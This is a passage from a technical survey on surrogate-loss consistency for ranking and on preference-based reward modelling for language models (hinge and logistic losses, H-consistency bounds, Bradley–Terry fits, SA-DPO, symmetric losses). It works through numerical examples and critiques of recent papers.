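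The hinge loss has no such solution. For any two kinds of email with different spam probabilities, taken alone, the loss is lowest when their scores differ by exactly 1, but three kinds cannot all differ from one another by 1. Suppose three equally common kinds have spam probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, which meet the conditions of Gao and Zhou's counterexample. Up to constants, the expected hinge loss is 1.04 for scores of 0, 1 and 2, and 1.02 for scores of 0, 0 and 1, which is the minimum. Minimizing the loss therefore gives the first two kinds the same score, and the AUC is 0.61 when 0.64 is possible.

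The hinge loss is thus calibrated for each pair but inconsistent for AUC. It is consistent if the labels contain no noise, meaning that every η is 0 or 1. Smoothing its corner, for example by squaring the loss, also makes it consistent.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*. They define AUC as the probability that a model is more confident in a right answer to a question than in a wrong one, and they measure confidence by the average log-probability per token. They studied GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers and compares each one's reward with the group's average. In their experiments with mathematics problems, accuracy rose during training while AUC fell.

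Wang and colleagues show that the GRPO update follows the gradient of a pairwise loss with φ(t) = −t, which is inconsistent for AUC. This loss has no minimum, so training can lower it forever by widening the gap for one pair while other pairs stay in the wrong order. It meets the conditions that Gao and Zhou state for consistency, so those conditions also need to require a lower bound on the loss. Wang and colleagues replaced this loss with the logistic loss and filtered out answers whose rewards were probably misleading. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, AUC improved by up to 15%, with accuracy similar to or better than GRPO's. The consistency theorem only partly supports this change, because it assumes a fixed distribution of answers, while training changes which answers the model gives.

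### One score per response

If A, B and C are responses to a prompt instead of pages, a reward model fitted to the 100 comparisons with the logistic loss ranks B first, even though people prefer A to both B and C. The mistake is hard to detect from the model's accuracy, because its ranking matches 55% of the comparisons and the best ordering matches only 57%.

Pairwise accuracy can also hide differences between reward models even when people's preferences form a consistent ranking. If the true order of three responses from best to worst is A, B, C, a model that ranks them B, A, C and one that ranks them A, C, B each get two of the three pairs right, but only the second picks the best response.

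## Calibrated losses with a limited model class

A reward model can also misrank responses because its formula is too simple. Suppose a developer scores each response by its number of sentences times a weight w, and fits w to comparisons. In 90% of the comparisons, people chose the response that was one sentence longer. In the other 10%, they chose one that was 20 sentences shorter. Let x be the number of sentences in the preferred response minus the number in the rejected one, so x is 1 or −20. The model's score gap is f(x) = wx. Every example has the label +1 because the model ranks a pair correctly when this gap is positive.

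Any positive w misranks only 10% of the comparisons. But the hinge risk is

0.9·max(0, 1 − w) + 0.1·max(0, 1 + 20w),

which equals 1 + 1.1w for w between −0.05 and 1. Lowering w reduces the risk until w = −0.05, where the second term reaches zero, and below that point the first term makes the risk rise again. The minimizer is therefore w = −0.05, with a risk of 0.945. This model prefers shorter responses and misranks 90% of the comparisons, however many the developer collects.

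Every other calibrated convex loss φ fails here too. The slope of the risk at w = 0 is φ′(0) times the average of x, and that average is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. Since φ′(0) is negative, the slope is positive and the best w lies below zero. For the logistic loss it is about −0.06. The error rate weights all misranked pairs equally, but a convex loss penalizes a misranked pair more when the difference in length is large, so a few pairs with large differences outweigh many with small ones.

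The classical theorem still holds here, because it compares the model with all functions. If the preferred responses all have ten sentences, for example, a score that peaks sharply at ten has zero hinge risk. Relative to that score, the fitted model has an excess hinge risk of 0.945, so the theorem allows an excess error rate of up to 0.945, and the actual excess is 0.9. Within the class of functions wx, however, the model has zero excess hinge risk but an excess error rate of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so no Γ with Γ(0) = 0 gives a valid bound within that class.

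### What linear classifiers can guarantee

In ordinary classification, adding a constant to wx would fix the example, but *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) shows that the same problem can arise even with a constant. For any convex loss, the paper constructs data on which some linear classifier has an arbitrarily low error rate while the surrogate's minimizer gets almost everything wrong. The data are in effect the length example with its values divided by 20 and half its points mirrored. The points at x = 0.05 and x = −0.05 have labels that match their signs, and a few points at 1 and −1 have the opposite labels. A constant does not help because the data are symmetric. Some failures were to be expected, because finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general, as is finding the best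 ordering in ranking.

A guarantee is possible if some linear classifier is right by a clear margin on most of the data. Suppose the features lie within distance 1 of the origin, the weights have length at most B, and y·f(x) ≥ 1 on all but a fraction ν of the examples. This classifier's hinge loss is zero on the examples that meet the margin and at most B + 1 on the rest, so its hinge risk is at most (B + 1)ν. The minimizer's hinge risk is no higher, and its error rate is also at most (B + 1)ν because the hinge loss is never below the 0–1 loss.

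In the length example, after the division by 20, B is 20 and ν is 0.1, so the bound is 2.1, which guarantees nothing. If only 0.1% of the comparisons had the large difference in length, the bound would be 0.021.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that no convex loss can improve on the hinge guarantee by more than a factor of about two, and some convex losses are much worse. With B = 20 and ν = 0.1%, the exponential loss can lead to an error rate of at least 12.5%. The worst case for the logistic loss grows in proportion to B, as it does for the hinge loss. The ψ-transform does not capture this difference between the exponential and logistic losses, since both have the same √(2t) bound.

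### When an inconsistent loss does better

Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, found a case in which an inconsistent loss gave higher test accuracy than one that is consistent over all functions. They generated data with 100 features and ten classes that linear scores could classify perfectly, trained linear scores on 10,000 examples, and repeated this five times. The consistent loss, which treated each class as a separate yes-or-no question and added up the logistic losses, averaged 87.5% test accuracy. The inconsistent loss, proposed by Crammer and Singer, is a hinge loss on the gap between the right class's score and the highest other score, and it averaged 94.4%.

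Long and Servedio attribute the difference to similarities among the classes. A good linear classifier had to give high scores to several classes at once. The sum of logistic losses penalizes every high score for a wrong class, even when the right class scores higher, while the Crammer–Singer loss depends only on the gap between the right class's score and the highest wrong-class score.

A loss is realizable H-consistent for a class H if, whenever some member of H makes no errors, driving the surrogate risk to its minimum within H drives the error rate to zero. The Crammer–Singer loss has this property for every class that is closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying a member by a constant gives another member. Multiplying the perfect member's scores by a large constant makes the correct label's score exceed every other score by more than 1 on almost all examples, so the surrogate risk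 is close to zero. The minimizer's surrogate risk is at least as low, and its error rate is no higher than its surrogate risk.

The same proof works for the logistic loss on the score gap, but not for the sum of separate logistic losses. Long and Servedio construct eight points on a circle that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, but the minimizer of that sum misclassifies at least 20% of the data. *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* (Zhang and Agarwal, 2020) derives a different class of scoring functions, which Zhong describes as piecewise linear, over which the separate losses do recover the best linear model.

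### H-consistency bounds and the minimizability gap

Real data rarely allow a perfect classifier. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, therefore developed bounds for any class and any distribution. Let R*(H) and R_φ*(H) be the lowest target and surrogate risks within the class H. The bounds have the form

R(f) − R*(H) + M(H) ≤ Γ(R_φ(f) − R_φ*(H) + M_φ(H)).

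The new terms are the minimizability gaps. For either loss, the gap is

lowest risk of any single member of H − E_x[lowest expected loss at x of any member of H].

The first quantity requires one member of the class for all inputs, while the second allows a different member at each input. In the length example, one w gives zero hinge loss at x = 1 and another gives zero at x = −20, so the average of these minimum losses is zero and the hinge gap is 0.945. The gap for the error rate is 0.1. Since Γ(t) = t for the hinge loss, the bound is 0.8 + 0.1 ≤ 0 + 0.945. It holds only because of the surrogate's gap, which training cannot reduce. Awasthi and colleagues also say that one cannot hope to estimate this gap.

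In this example the new bound is the classical one rearranged, because wx can take any value at each x. The two bounds differ when the class limits the scores. For weighted sums of the features plus a constant of size at most B, the hinge loss has Γ(t) = t/min(B, 1), because no score can exceed B when all the features are zero. With B = 0.1, an excess hinge loss of 0.02 (including the gap) allows an excess error rate of up to 0.2.

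In classification, the gap is zero if the class contains all functions or has the same lowest risk as all functions, according to *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024). Otherwise it is at most the approximation error, which is the lowest risk in the class minus the lowest risk over all functions. The paper shows that the gap is smaller than this error whenever the class cannot reach the best score even at single inputs. In the extreme case where all the data have the same x, the class's best member at that x is also its best member overall, so the gap is zero however poor the class is.

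In ranking, the minimizability gap can be positive even when the model can give each item any score, because each item's score is used in more than one pair. For the 100 comparisons of pages A, B and C in the previous section, the lowest logistic risk is about 0.684 with three scores and 0.660 if each pair could have its own score difference, so the minimizability gap is about 0.02. With Γ(t) = √(2t), the bound limits the minimizer's excess ranking error to 0.22, but the actual excess is 0.02.

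### A theorem about one pair of responses

For many ranking models, no meaningful bound of this kind exists. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) proved this in *H-Consistency Bounds for Pairwise Misranking Loss Surrogates* for equicontinuous classes of linear models and neural networks. A class is equicontinuous if, for any ε > 0, there is a distance within which no member of the class changes its score by more than ε. If the weights are bounded, two items with almost the same features always get almost the same score.

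*Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) restores the guarantee by letting the model abstain, for a penalty, on pairs of items less than γ apart. For linear models with weights of length at most W, the hinge loss then has Γ(t) = t/min(Wγ, 1). In a test on CIFAR-10 images where the model abstained on pairs less than 0.5 apart, the average loss was 8.33% with a penalty of 0.1 per abstention and 8.36% with a penalty of 0.5. These figures imply that only about one pair in a thousand was that close.

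*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) extends the negative result to the losses used to train language models on preferences. It calls a class equicontinuous if, for every ε > 0, some prompt has two different responses whose scores differ by less than ε under every function in the class. The usual definition restricts the scores of all nearby inputs, but this one needs only a single pair for each ε, so the theorem covers more classes. The theorem also assumes that the class can rank every pair either way and contains the zero function, which gives every response a score of zero.

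The proof uses a distribution with only one pair:

- Choose an ε and a pair whose scores no member can separate by ε. Let all the data consist of this pair, with people always preferring the second response.
- Some member ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest error in the class is zero. With only one pair, both minimizability gaps are zero as well.
- The zero function ties the two responses. By convention a tie counts as ranking the first one higher, so its error is 1.
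- The surrogate loss of the zero function is φ(0), and no member can get below φ(ε). Its excess surrogate risk within the class is therefore at most φ(0) − φ(ε).
- The bound then requires 1 ≤ Γ(φ(0) − φ(ε)). As ε shrinks, the argument goes to zero, so if Γ is continuous at zero, Γ(0) ≥ 1.

Since Γ is non-decreasing, it is at least 1 everywhere. No error rate exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous. For the logistic loss with ε = 0.01, the zero function is always wrong but has an excess risk of at most 0.005. The example does not depend on counting ties as errors, because a member of the class that ranks the pair the wrong way has an excess risk of at most 0.01.

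### Adding a margin

Mohri and Zhong propose requiring a minimum gap between the scores in each pair. Suppose that every member of the class has a gap of at least γ on every pair, and that for each pair, some members have a gap of exactly γ in each direction. The bound then holds with Γ(t) = t/(φ(−γ) − φ(γ)), which is t/γ for the logistic loss. However, a continuous model cannot meet this condition if its preference between two responses reverses as the prompt varies continuously, because the gap has to pass through zero.

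They therefore move the margin into the loss, replacing φ(gap) with φ(gap − γ). A misranked pair has a gap of zero or less, so its shifted loss is at least φ(−γ). It follows that

ranking error ≤ average shifted loss / φ(−γ).

Expressed as an H-consistency bound, this result has an additional term called the margin approximation gap. To define the gap, let the shifted loss and the ranking error each take the lowest value that the class can reach on each pair. The gap is the average of these losses divided by φ(−γ), minus the average of these errors.

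Mohri and Zhong claim that a margin is necessary for consistency, but this argument also works at γ = 0, where the logistic loss has φ(0) = ln 2. A positive margin does not help in the one-pair example either. No member of the class can get the shifted loss below φ(ε − γ), which is almost φ(−γ), so the extra term is close to 1 and the new bound is as uninformative there as the old one. For the exponential loss, the shift has no effect beyond multiplying the loss by e^γ.

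A fixed margin also pushes a model to separate responses that mean the same thing. Mohri and Zhong therefore make the margin proportional to the difference in meaning, using the loss

φ(gap − τ·d(y, y′)),

where d is a distance between the responses and τ is a constant. To measure d, they represent each response as a vector that reflects its meaning and take one minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors. They call the method Structure-Aware DPO, or SA-DPO. As in Direct Preference Optimization, the policy's own probabilities supply the scores. Their theorem covers a version that divides each pair's loss by φ(−τ·d), a weighting that the SA-DPO objective leaves out.

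The distance has to reflect what matters to users. A proof and a copy with one wrong sign may have almost the same vector, so SA-DPO would require little separation between them. For code, Mohri and Zhong suggest edit distance, but a program and a copy with a one-character bug are also very close by that measure. Their third suggestion, the difference between the scores a stronger reward model gives the two responses, avoids the problem if such a model is available.

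### Margins larger than the model can reach

Suppose that a model's score gaps cannot exceed K. If the developer sets a margin γ above K, even a perfect ranking has a shifted loss of at least φ(K − γ), so the guaranteed error can never fall below

φ(K − γ)/φ(−γ).

Mohri and Zhong call this ratio the margin-capacity profile. For the loss max(0, 1 − gap)^k, it equals (1 − K/(1 + γ))^k, so a higher power k gives a lower floor. The table shows the floor for K = 1.

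| Margin γ | Logistic loss | Squared hinge (k = 2) | Cubic hinge (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

For every loss in the table, the floor rises toward 1 as the margin γ grows. (Mohri and Zhong write that it falls to zero for the hinge family at large margins, but their formula gives the opposite.) But a larger margin also increases the divisor φ(−γ), so the excess shifted loss counts for less. The best margin therefore depends on how close training gets to the minimum and how large a gap the model can produce.

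### The experiments

Mohri and Zhong first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 pairs of nearly identical responses. The loss stalled at 0.17 with DPO and fell to 0.003 with SA-DPO. They attribute this to relaxing the margin for synonyms, but relaxation cannot explain the result, because DPO has no margin and the two losses are the same when the distance is zero. SA-DPO also separated the synonyms more than DPO did (6.3 against 1.7), which is the opposite of its purpose.

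A second test compared losses on human comparisons with a margin of 1. Final ranking accuracy was 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for a squared loss and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. People's judgments are noisy, so the 99.7% probably reflects how well the model fitted its training comparisons rather than how well it would rank new ones.

In the larger experiments, Mohri and Zhong trained the Llama model on 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI judgments of responses, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on DPO-Mix-7k, also public. They compared SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, which uses a fixed margin and no reference policy. The average margin was about 0.7 for both SimPO and SA-DPO. The table gives ranking accuracy on test pairs, averaged over five runs, with each test set split at the median distance in meaning.

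| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, less similar half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, more similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most similar fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, less similar half | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, more similar half | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO's gains of about two percentage points over DPO are larger than the variation between runs. On UltraFeedback, its advantage in the more similar half comes entirely from the most similar pairs, since the averages imply that DPO was at least as accurate on the rest of that half. The comparison with SimPO does not isolate the effect of a variable margin, because SimPO also drops the reference policy. A comparison with fixed-margin DPO would have isolated it better.

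They also had the Qwen models answer 200 new prompts. PairRM, a learned model of preferences, ranked SA-DPO's response above DPO's 58.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 65%, so SA-DPO is probably better by PairRM's ranking, though perhaps only slightly. The result does not show whether people would also prefer SA-DPO's responses.

### Does the theorem apply to a trained reward model?

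The theorem in *Mind the Gap* does not prove the paper's claim that a model can drive the surrogate loss to zero and still have a high ranking error. In the one-pair example, only the excess loss within the class goes to zero. The logistic loss itself stays near ln 2, or 0.69, which is what a model gets by scoring all responses equally, so a developer who looked at the loss would see that the model had learned nothing. The lowest loss over all functions is zero, so the excess over all functions is also about 0.69. At that level the classical bound allows an error rate of 1, so the two theorems are compatible.

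The theorem's assumptions are also harder to satisfy than they seem. If a class is closed under scaling and can rank a pair correctly, it can separate that pair by any amount, so it is not equicontinuous even in Mohri and Zhong's sense. They apply the theorem to language models, but elsewhere they describe these models as having unbounded scores that training can scale up. They also prove that the logistic loss is consistent for such models on a finite set of comparisons without noise. In that setting, if n comparisons have equal weight and the average logistic loss is below (ln 2)/n, the model ranks them all correctly.

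A limit on length causes a further difficulty because it leaves only finitely many prompts and responses. If the class can rank every pair either way, there is some smallest amount by which it can separate any pair, and the definition fails for any ε below that. This offers only limited reassurance, because if that amount is 0.01, Γ must still reach 1 at an excess of 0.005, and few developers could be sure of getting that close to the minimum.

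The theorem also describes the worst case over distributions. Typical training data contain many kinds of pairs. If the model cannot separate 2% of the pairs, misranking all of those adds at most two percentage points to the error rate. People will have no clear preference on many of them, so either order is almost equally good.

A typical reward model is therefore unlikely to fail as completely as the one in the proof, but its training loss may still guarantee little. For any model class, the ranking error is at most the logistic loss divided by ln 2, so a model with a loss of 0.1 on new comparisons misranks at most 14% of them. Human disagreement usually keeps the loss well above 0.1. If people split 75–25 on every pair, the bound is 81% even for the best possible model, which misranks 25%. Subtracting the lowest possible loss would give a tighter bound, but the developer does not know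 that loss and could at best estimate it by asking several people about the same pairs.

The pairs in the proof are most worrying when a small difference in wording, such as a wrong sign, makes a large difference in quality. A developer can test for this by pairing correct responses with copies that each contain one serious error. Such pairs may be rare in ordinary comparisons, so average accuracy on those comparisons could hide the problem.

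## Reward models fitted to comparisons

The guarantees in the last two sections concern which of two responses people prefer. Most reward models rest on a stronger assumption about how often people prefer it. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response y to a prompt has a true reward r(y), and that people prefer y to y′ with probability

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The target is now the true reward. The proxy is the logistic loss −ln σ(gap), where the gap is the fitted reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one.

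This loss is the log score of the preference probability that the fitted rewards imply. The log score is strictly proper, so its expected value is lowest only when that probability is right for every pair people compare. Since σ is strictly increasing, the differences between the fitted rewards of those pairs are then right too. So if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the class contains the true reward, the minimizer recovers the true reward up to a constant for each prompt. This also requires that chains of comparisons connect all the responses to that prompt.

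The constant does not affect the choice among responses to one prompt, since adding c to all their rewards leaves their order unchanged. The optimized policy also stays the same, because both π_ref(y)·exp(β r(y)) and the normalizer Z are multiplied by e^(βc), which cancels. The constant would matter to a developer who wanted to find the prompts the model answers worst, because rewards for different prompts have no common zero.

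If a reward model's logistic risk exceeds the minimum by t, Pinsker's inequality bounds the average error in its preference probabilities by √(t/2). The rewards can be much further off when people nearly always agree. If people prefer one response to another 99% of the time and the model predicts 99.9%, the excess risk on that pair is only 0.014, but the difference between the two rewards is 6.9 when it should be 4.6.

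### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Real preferences may not fit the model at all. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what the logistic loss recovers in that case. Suppose people prefer y to y′ with probability ω and the fitted rewards imply q. On each pair, the excess log score is the KL divergence between these two probabilities, so training minimizes

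Σ w(y, y′)·KL(ω‖q), summed over pairs,

where w(y, y′) is the share of comparisons that involve the pair. The result is a projection: the Bradley–Terry model closest to people's preferences, with the most weight on the pairs that developers collect most often.

These weights can change which response ranks first. In the 100 comparisons of A, B and C from the ranking section, minimizing the logistic loss ranked B first, although A won 11 of its 20 comparisons with B. If people had compared A and B 40 times, with A still winning 55%, it would have ranked A first.

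*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses a different projection, which fits the scores to each pair's log-odds by least squares. Every pair counts equally, no matter how often people compared it. But the log-odds of a unanimous preference are infinite, so the method has to cap them, and pairs with lopsided preferences can still dominate the fit.

Pukdee and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for the Bradley–Terry model to hold. Suppose developers draw the preferred response from a distribution p₊ and, independently, the rejected one from p₋. When y and y′ appear together, the odds that y is the preferred one are

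p₊(y)·p₋(y′) / (p₊(y′)·p₋(y)).

The logarithm of these odds is r(y) − r(y′), where r(y) = ln(p₊(y)/p₋(y)), so the model holds exactly. Conversely, any preferences that fit the model could have come from such a procedure.

Developers can meet this condition by sampling preferred responses from a strong model and rejected ones from a weak model. But the reward then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to produce a given response. Suppose 30% of the strong model's responses use bullet points, compared with 10% of the weak model's, and the responses are otherwise alike. Bullet points then raise the reward by ln(0.3/0.1) − ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ 1.35, whether or not anyone likes them. The condition usually fails when someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then far from independent.

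In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that they no longer fitted the model but had the same projection. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted rewards were close to the same target in both cases. The average error in the preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. More data would reduce the first error towards zero, but the second could not fall below some positive value.

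### Margin and connectivity

How many comparisons does a reward model need? A fitted model ranks a pair correctly whenever the error in its gap is smaller than the true gap, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs whose gap is off by more than k is at most the mean squared error of the gaps divided by k². For any k, this gives

accuracy ≥ P(margin ≥ k) − C/(k²·λ),

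where C depends on the model class and typically shrinks like 1/√n with n comparisons.

The number λ, the connectivity of the data, is the smallest value of a ratio over any two reward functions in the class. The numerator is the mean squared difference between the two functions' gaps on the pairs in the data, and the denominator is the variance of the difference between their scores on the test responses. If people never compare one group of responses with another, adding a constant to one group's rewards leaves every gap in the data unchanged, so λ is zero when the class allows this.

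To test this on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained four linear reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, using a Llama model's internal representations as features. They evaluated them on UltraFeedback prompts, using labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Average fitted margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
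| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Reward models trained on SHP were more accurate than those trained on the two safety datasets, despite SHP's smaller margin, which fits the theory. But HH-RLHF had almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and a slightly larger margin, and models trained on it were no more accurate. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test prompts. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity, margin and prompt match.

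### When only the noise model is wrong

Suppose a true reward exists and people usually prefer the better response, but the curve that turns reward gaps into preference probabilities, called the link function, is not σ. If people compare every pair equally often, the logistic loss ranks responses by total wins. Under any increasing link, a higher true reward brings more expected wins, so the fitted rewards preserve the true order but not the sizes of the gaps.

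The order can also fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. Let A, B, C and D have true rewards of 3, 2.8, 1.4 and 0, and suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model but click the wrong button 20% of the time. A beats D 77% of the time, while B beats C and C beats D 68% of the time. If developers collect only these three kinds of comparison, the logistic loss can fit all three rates perfectly, with scores of 1.22 for A, 1.52 for B, 0.76 for C and 0 for D. These scores rank B above A because the wrong clicks shrink the large gap between A and D by more than they shrink the two smaller gaps between B and D combined. B still comes first if each of the other three pairs makes up 1% of the data.

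Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses in the same order as the true reward, a property called order consistency. This is enough for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, because any increasing transformation of the reward leads to the same choice.

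Their theorem derives order consistency from agreement with the annotators, but it requires extremely clean labels. Even if a model agrees with the annotators on 99% of pairs, the theorem guarantees the right order on at most 60%. In their experiments, between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong.

Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to predict, from a response alone, whether it wins its comparison. The classifier estimates the response's win rate, which rises with its true reward under any increasing link if all responses face the same mix of opponents. They compared such classifiers with Bradley–Terry reward models in over 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two datasets, and varying amounts of data and noise. They used each trained model to pick the best of 500 responses, and a separate "golden" reward model to supply the labels and score the picks. The classifiers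 generally did better, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

The simulated annotators in these runs chose each response with probability σ(b·gap), for values of b from 0.5 to 10, so the Bradley–Terry model was correct throughout. The runs therefore do not test the effect of a wrong link, and the classifiers' advantage must come from how they handle limited, noisy data.

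Sun and colleagues also found that comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. A golden reward model can easily make such comparisons, but people might struggle to say whether a recipe is better than a proof. The experiments did not test how well people make these comparisons.

### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

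Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, change the loss instead. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z). If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped at random, the expected loss for a gap z becomes

(1 − ε)·ℓ(z) + ε·ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)·ℓ(z) + εK.

For ε below one half, the noise only rescales and shifts the risk, so the minimizer is the same as with clean labels.

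According to their second theorem, every calibrated loss produces the right order if people compare all pairs and most people prefer the better response in each. The example with A, B, C and D shows that this is false for the logistic loss. The proof assumes that one set of scores can give every pair its best gap, which is often impossible for the logistic loss, as in the ranking examples. The sigmoid loss avoids the problem because it always favours a wider gap in the right direction, so ranking the responses correctly and multiplying the scores by a large number brings the loss on every pair close to its minimum at once.

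Minimizing this loss therefore ranks A first, as long as people compare each pair some of the time. However, the sizes of the resulting scores carry no information about the sizes of the rewards. The sigmoid loss is also not convex, so training may get stuck before reaching the minimum.

Nishimori and colleagues tested the logistic and sigmoid losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher reward. Flipping 40% of the labels reduced accuracy from 89.8% to 58.3% with the logistic loss and from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback comparisons. With 40% of the labels flipped, an AI judge preferred the model's responses to reference responses 55.5% of the time with the logistic loss and 60.7% with the sigmoid loss.

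The theory assumes that the chance of a flipped label does not depend on the responses, but people probably make more mistakes when the responses are close in quality. Nishimori and colleagues also mention annotators who always favour GPT-4's response over an older model's. If every pair contains one response from each model, these labels contain no information about quality, so no loss function can recover quality from them.

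### Recovering sizes with an unknown link

Comparisons can reveal more than the order of rewards, even when the link is unknown. Suppose people prefer A to B as often as they prefer B to C. Under any strictly increasing link, the two reward gaps are equal, so the gap between A and C is twice as large as either. Any other pair with the same win rate as A against C has the same gap. Repeating this process puts rewards on a common scale, though its unit is unknown.

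Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, makes this argument precise. If two sets of gaps both explain the preferences, some increasing function m turns one into the other. Gaps add up along a chain of three responses, so

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

If the data contain a rich enough variety of gaps, only multiplication by a constant satisfies this equation. The argument fails with only two possible responses because there are no chains.

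The unknown unit matters because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimized policy as doubling β. Kallus therefore limits the policy's KL divergence from the reference and chooses β to reach that limit, so the unit cancels out. If the policy class contains the best policy within the limit, Kallus's methods converge to it under further technical conditions. A logistic fit may not converge to it if the link is not logistic.

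One of these methods alternates between improving the policy and fitting an increasing curve to the win rates. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) rates sports teams and tennis players using a similar alternation.

Win rates measure reward gaps on a common scale only if the link function between them is the same for every prompt. If annotators check medical answers more carefully than poems, the same win rate corresponds to a smaller reward gap on medical prompts than on poetry prompts.

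### Why averages need sizes

Choosing the best of several responses requires only their order, but a policy assigns probabilities to responses, and its value is the average true reward under those probabilities. Suppose a developer must choose between a policy that always gives response B and one that gives A or C with equal probability. The table shows two sets of true rewards that rank the three responses in the same order.

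| Rewards of A, B and C | Always B | A or C, half the time each |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.8, 0 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 2, 0.2, 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

The better policy depends on where B lies between A and C. The order alone does not determine this, but win rates do if the Bradley–Terry model holds, because A beats B 55% of the time in the first case and 86% in the second.

Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a reward model ranks all responses correctly, the optimized policy has a higher average true reward than the reference policy, unless all responses are equally good. Optimization multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that rises with the fitted reward, and therefore with the true reward. The improvement equals the covariance of that factor and the true reward, which is positive.

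The result can still be far from the best available. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) consider a model that cannot tell three kinds of query apart and must use one strategy for all of them. To illustrate their example with numbers, suppose strategy A is worth 1, 1 and 0 on the three kinds, B is worth 0, 0 and 1, and C is worth 0.9 on each. C is best, with a total of 2.7 to A's 2. But A wins four pairwise comparisons, C three and B two, so a reward model that ranks by total wins chooses A. Zhao and colleagues prove that every method that uses only the order of preferences can fail this way. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the trained model is worse than the best achievable one for some objectives, by a factor that grows at least like the square root of the number of strategies.

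*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves a related impossibility result and questions whether win rates solve the problem in practice. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model therefore scores both improvements about equally, although correct medical advice matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison per pair, so the win rate has to be estimated from similar pairs.

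They instead asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for over 25,000 pairs, and used squared error to fit differences in reward to these amounts. The annotators reported needing only 6–10% more time than for ordinary comparisons. On new pairs, the resulting model predicted the amounts with 56% lower squared error than a model trained only on which response was preferred. This shows that the amounts contain a consistent signal, but the test favours the model trained on amounts because it is scored on the same scale.

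The Bradley–Terry model describes how choices vary for a given pair and doesn't restrict how gaps vary from one pair to another. The amounts can therefore have a non-logistic distribution without contradicting the model, contrary to another of Whitfill and Slocum's arguments.

*GOPO* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains the policy on the ranks of the rewards, on the grounds that their sizes are unreliable. This protects against badly scaled rewards, but it treats the two cases in the table alike.

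### Fitting ratings or their differences

When people or other models supply numerical ratings, developers can fit the reward model to each rating or to the difference between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt. A model that predicts ratings accurately also predicts their differences accurately, and *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses the mean squared error on single responses to bound the error in ordering pairs. But a model can predict differences accurately and still get the ratings wrong, because an error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels when one rating is subtracted from another.

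*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how fitting ratings can reverse the order of two kinds of answer. Suppose half the prompts are easy, and every response to an easy prompt gets 6 extra points. A direct answer is always 1 point better than a hedged answer to the same prompt, but direct answers make up 25% of the answers to easy prompts and 75% of those to hard ones. Direct answers then average 2.5 points and hedged answers 4.5.

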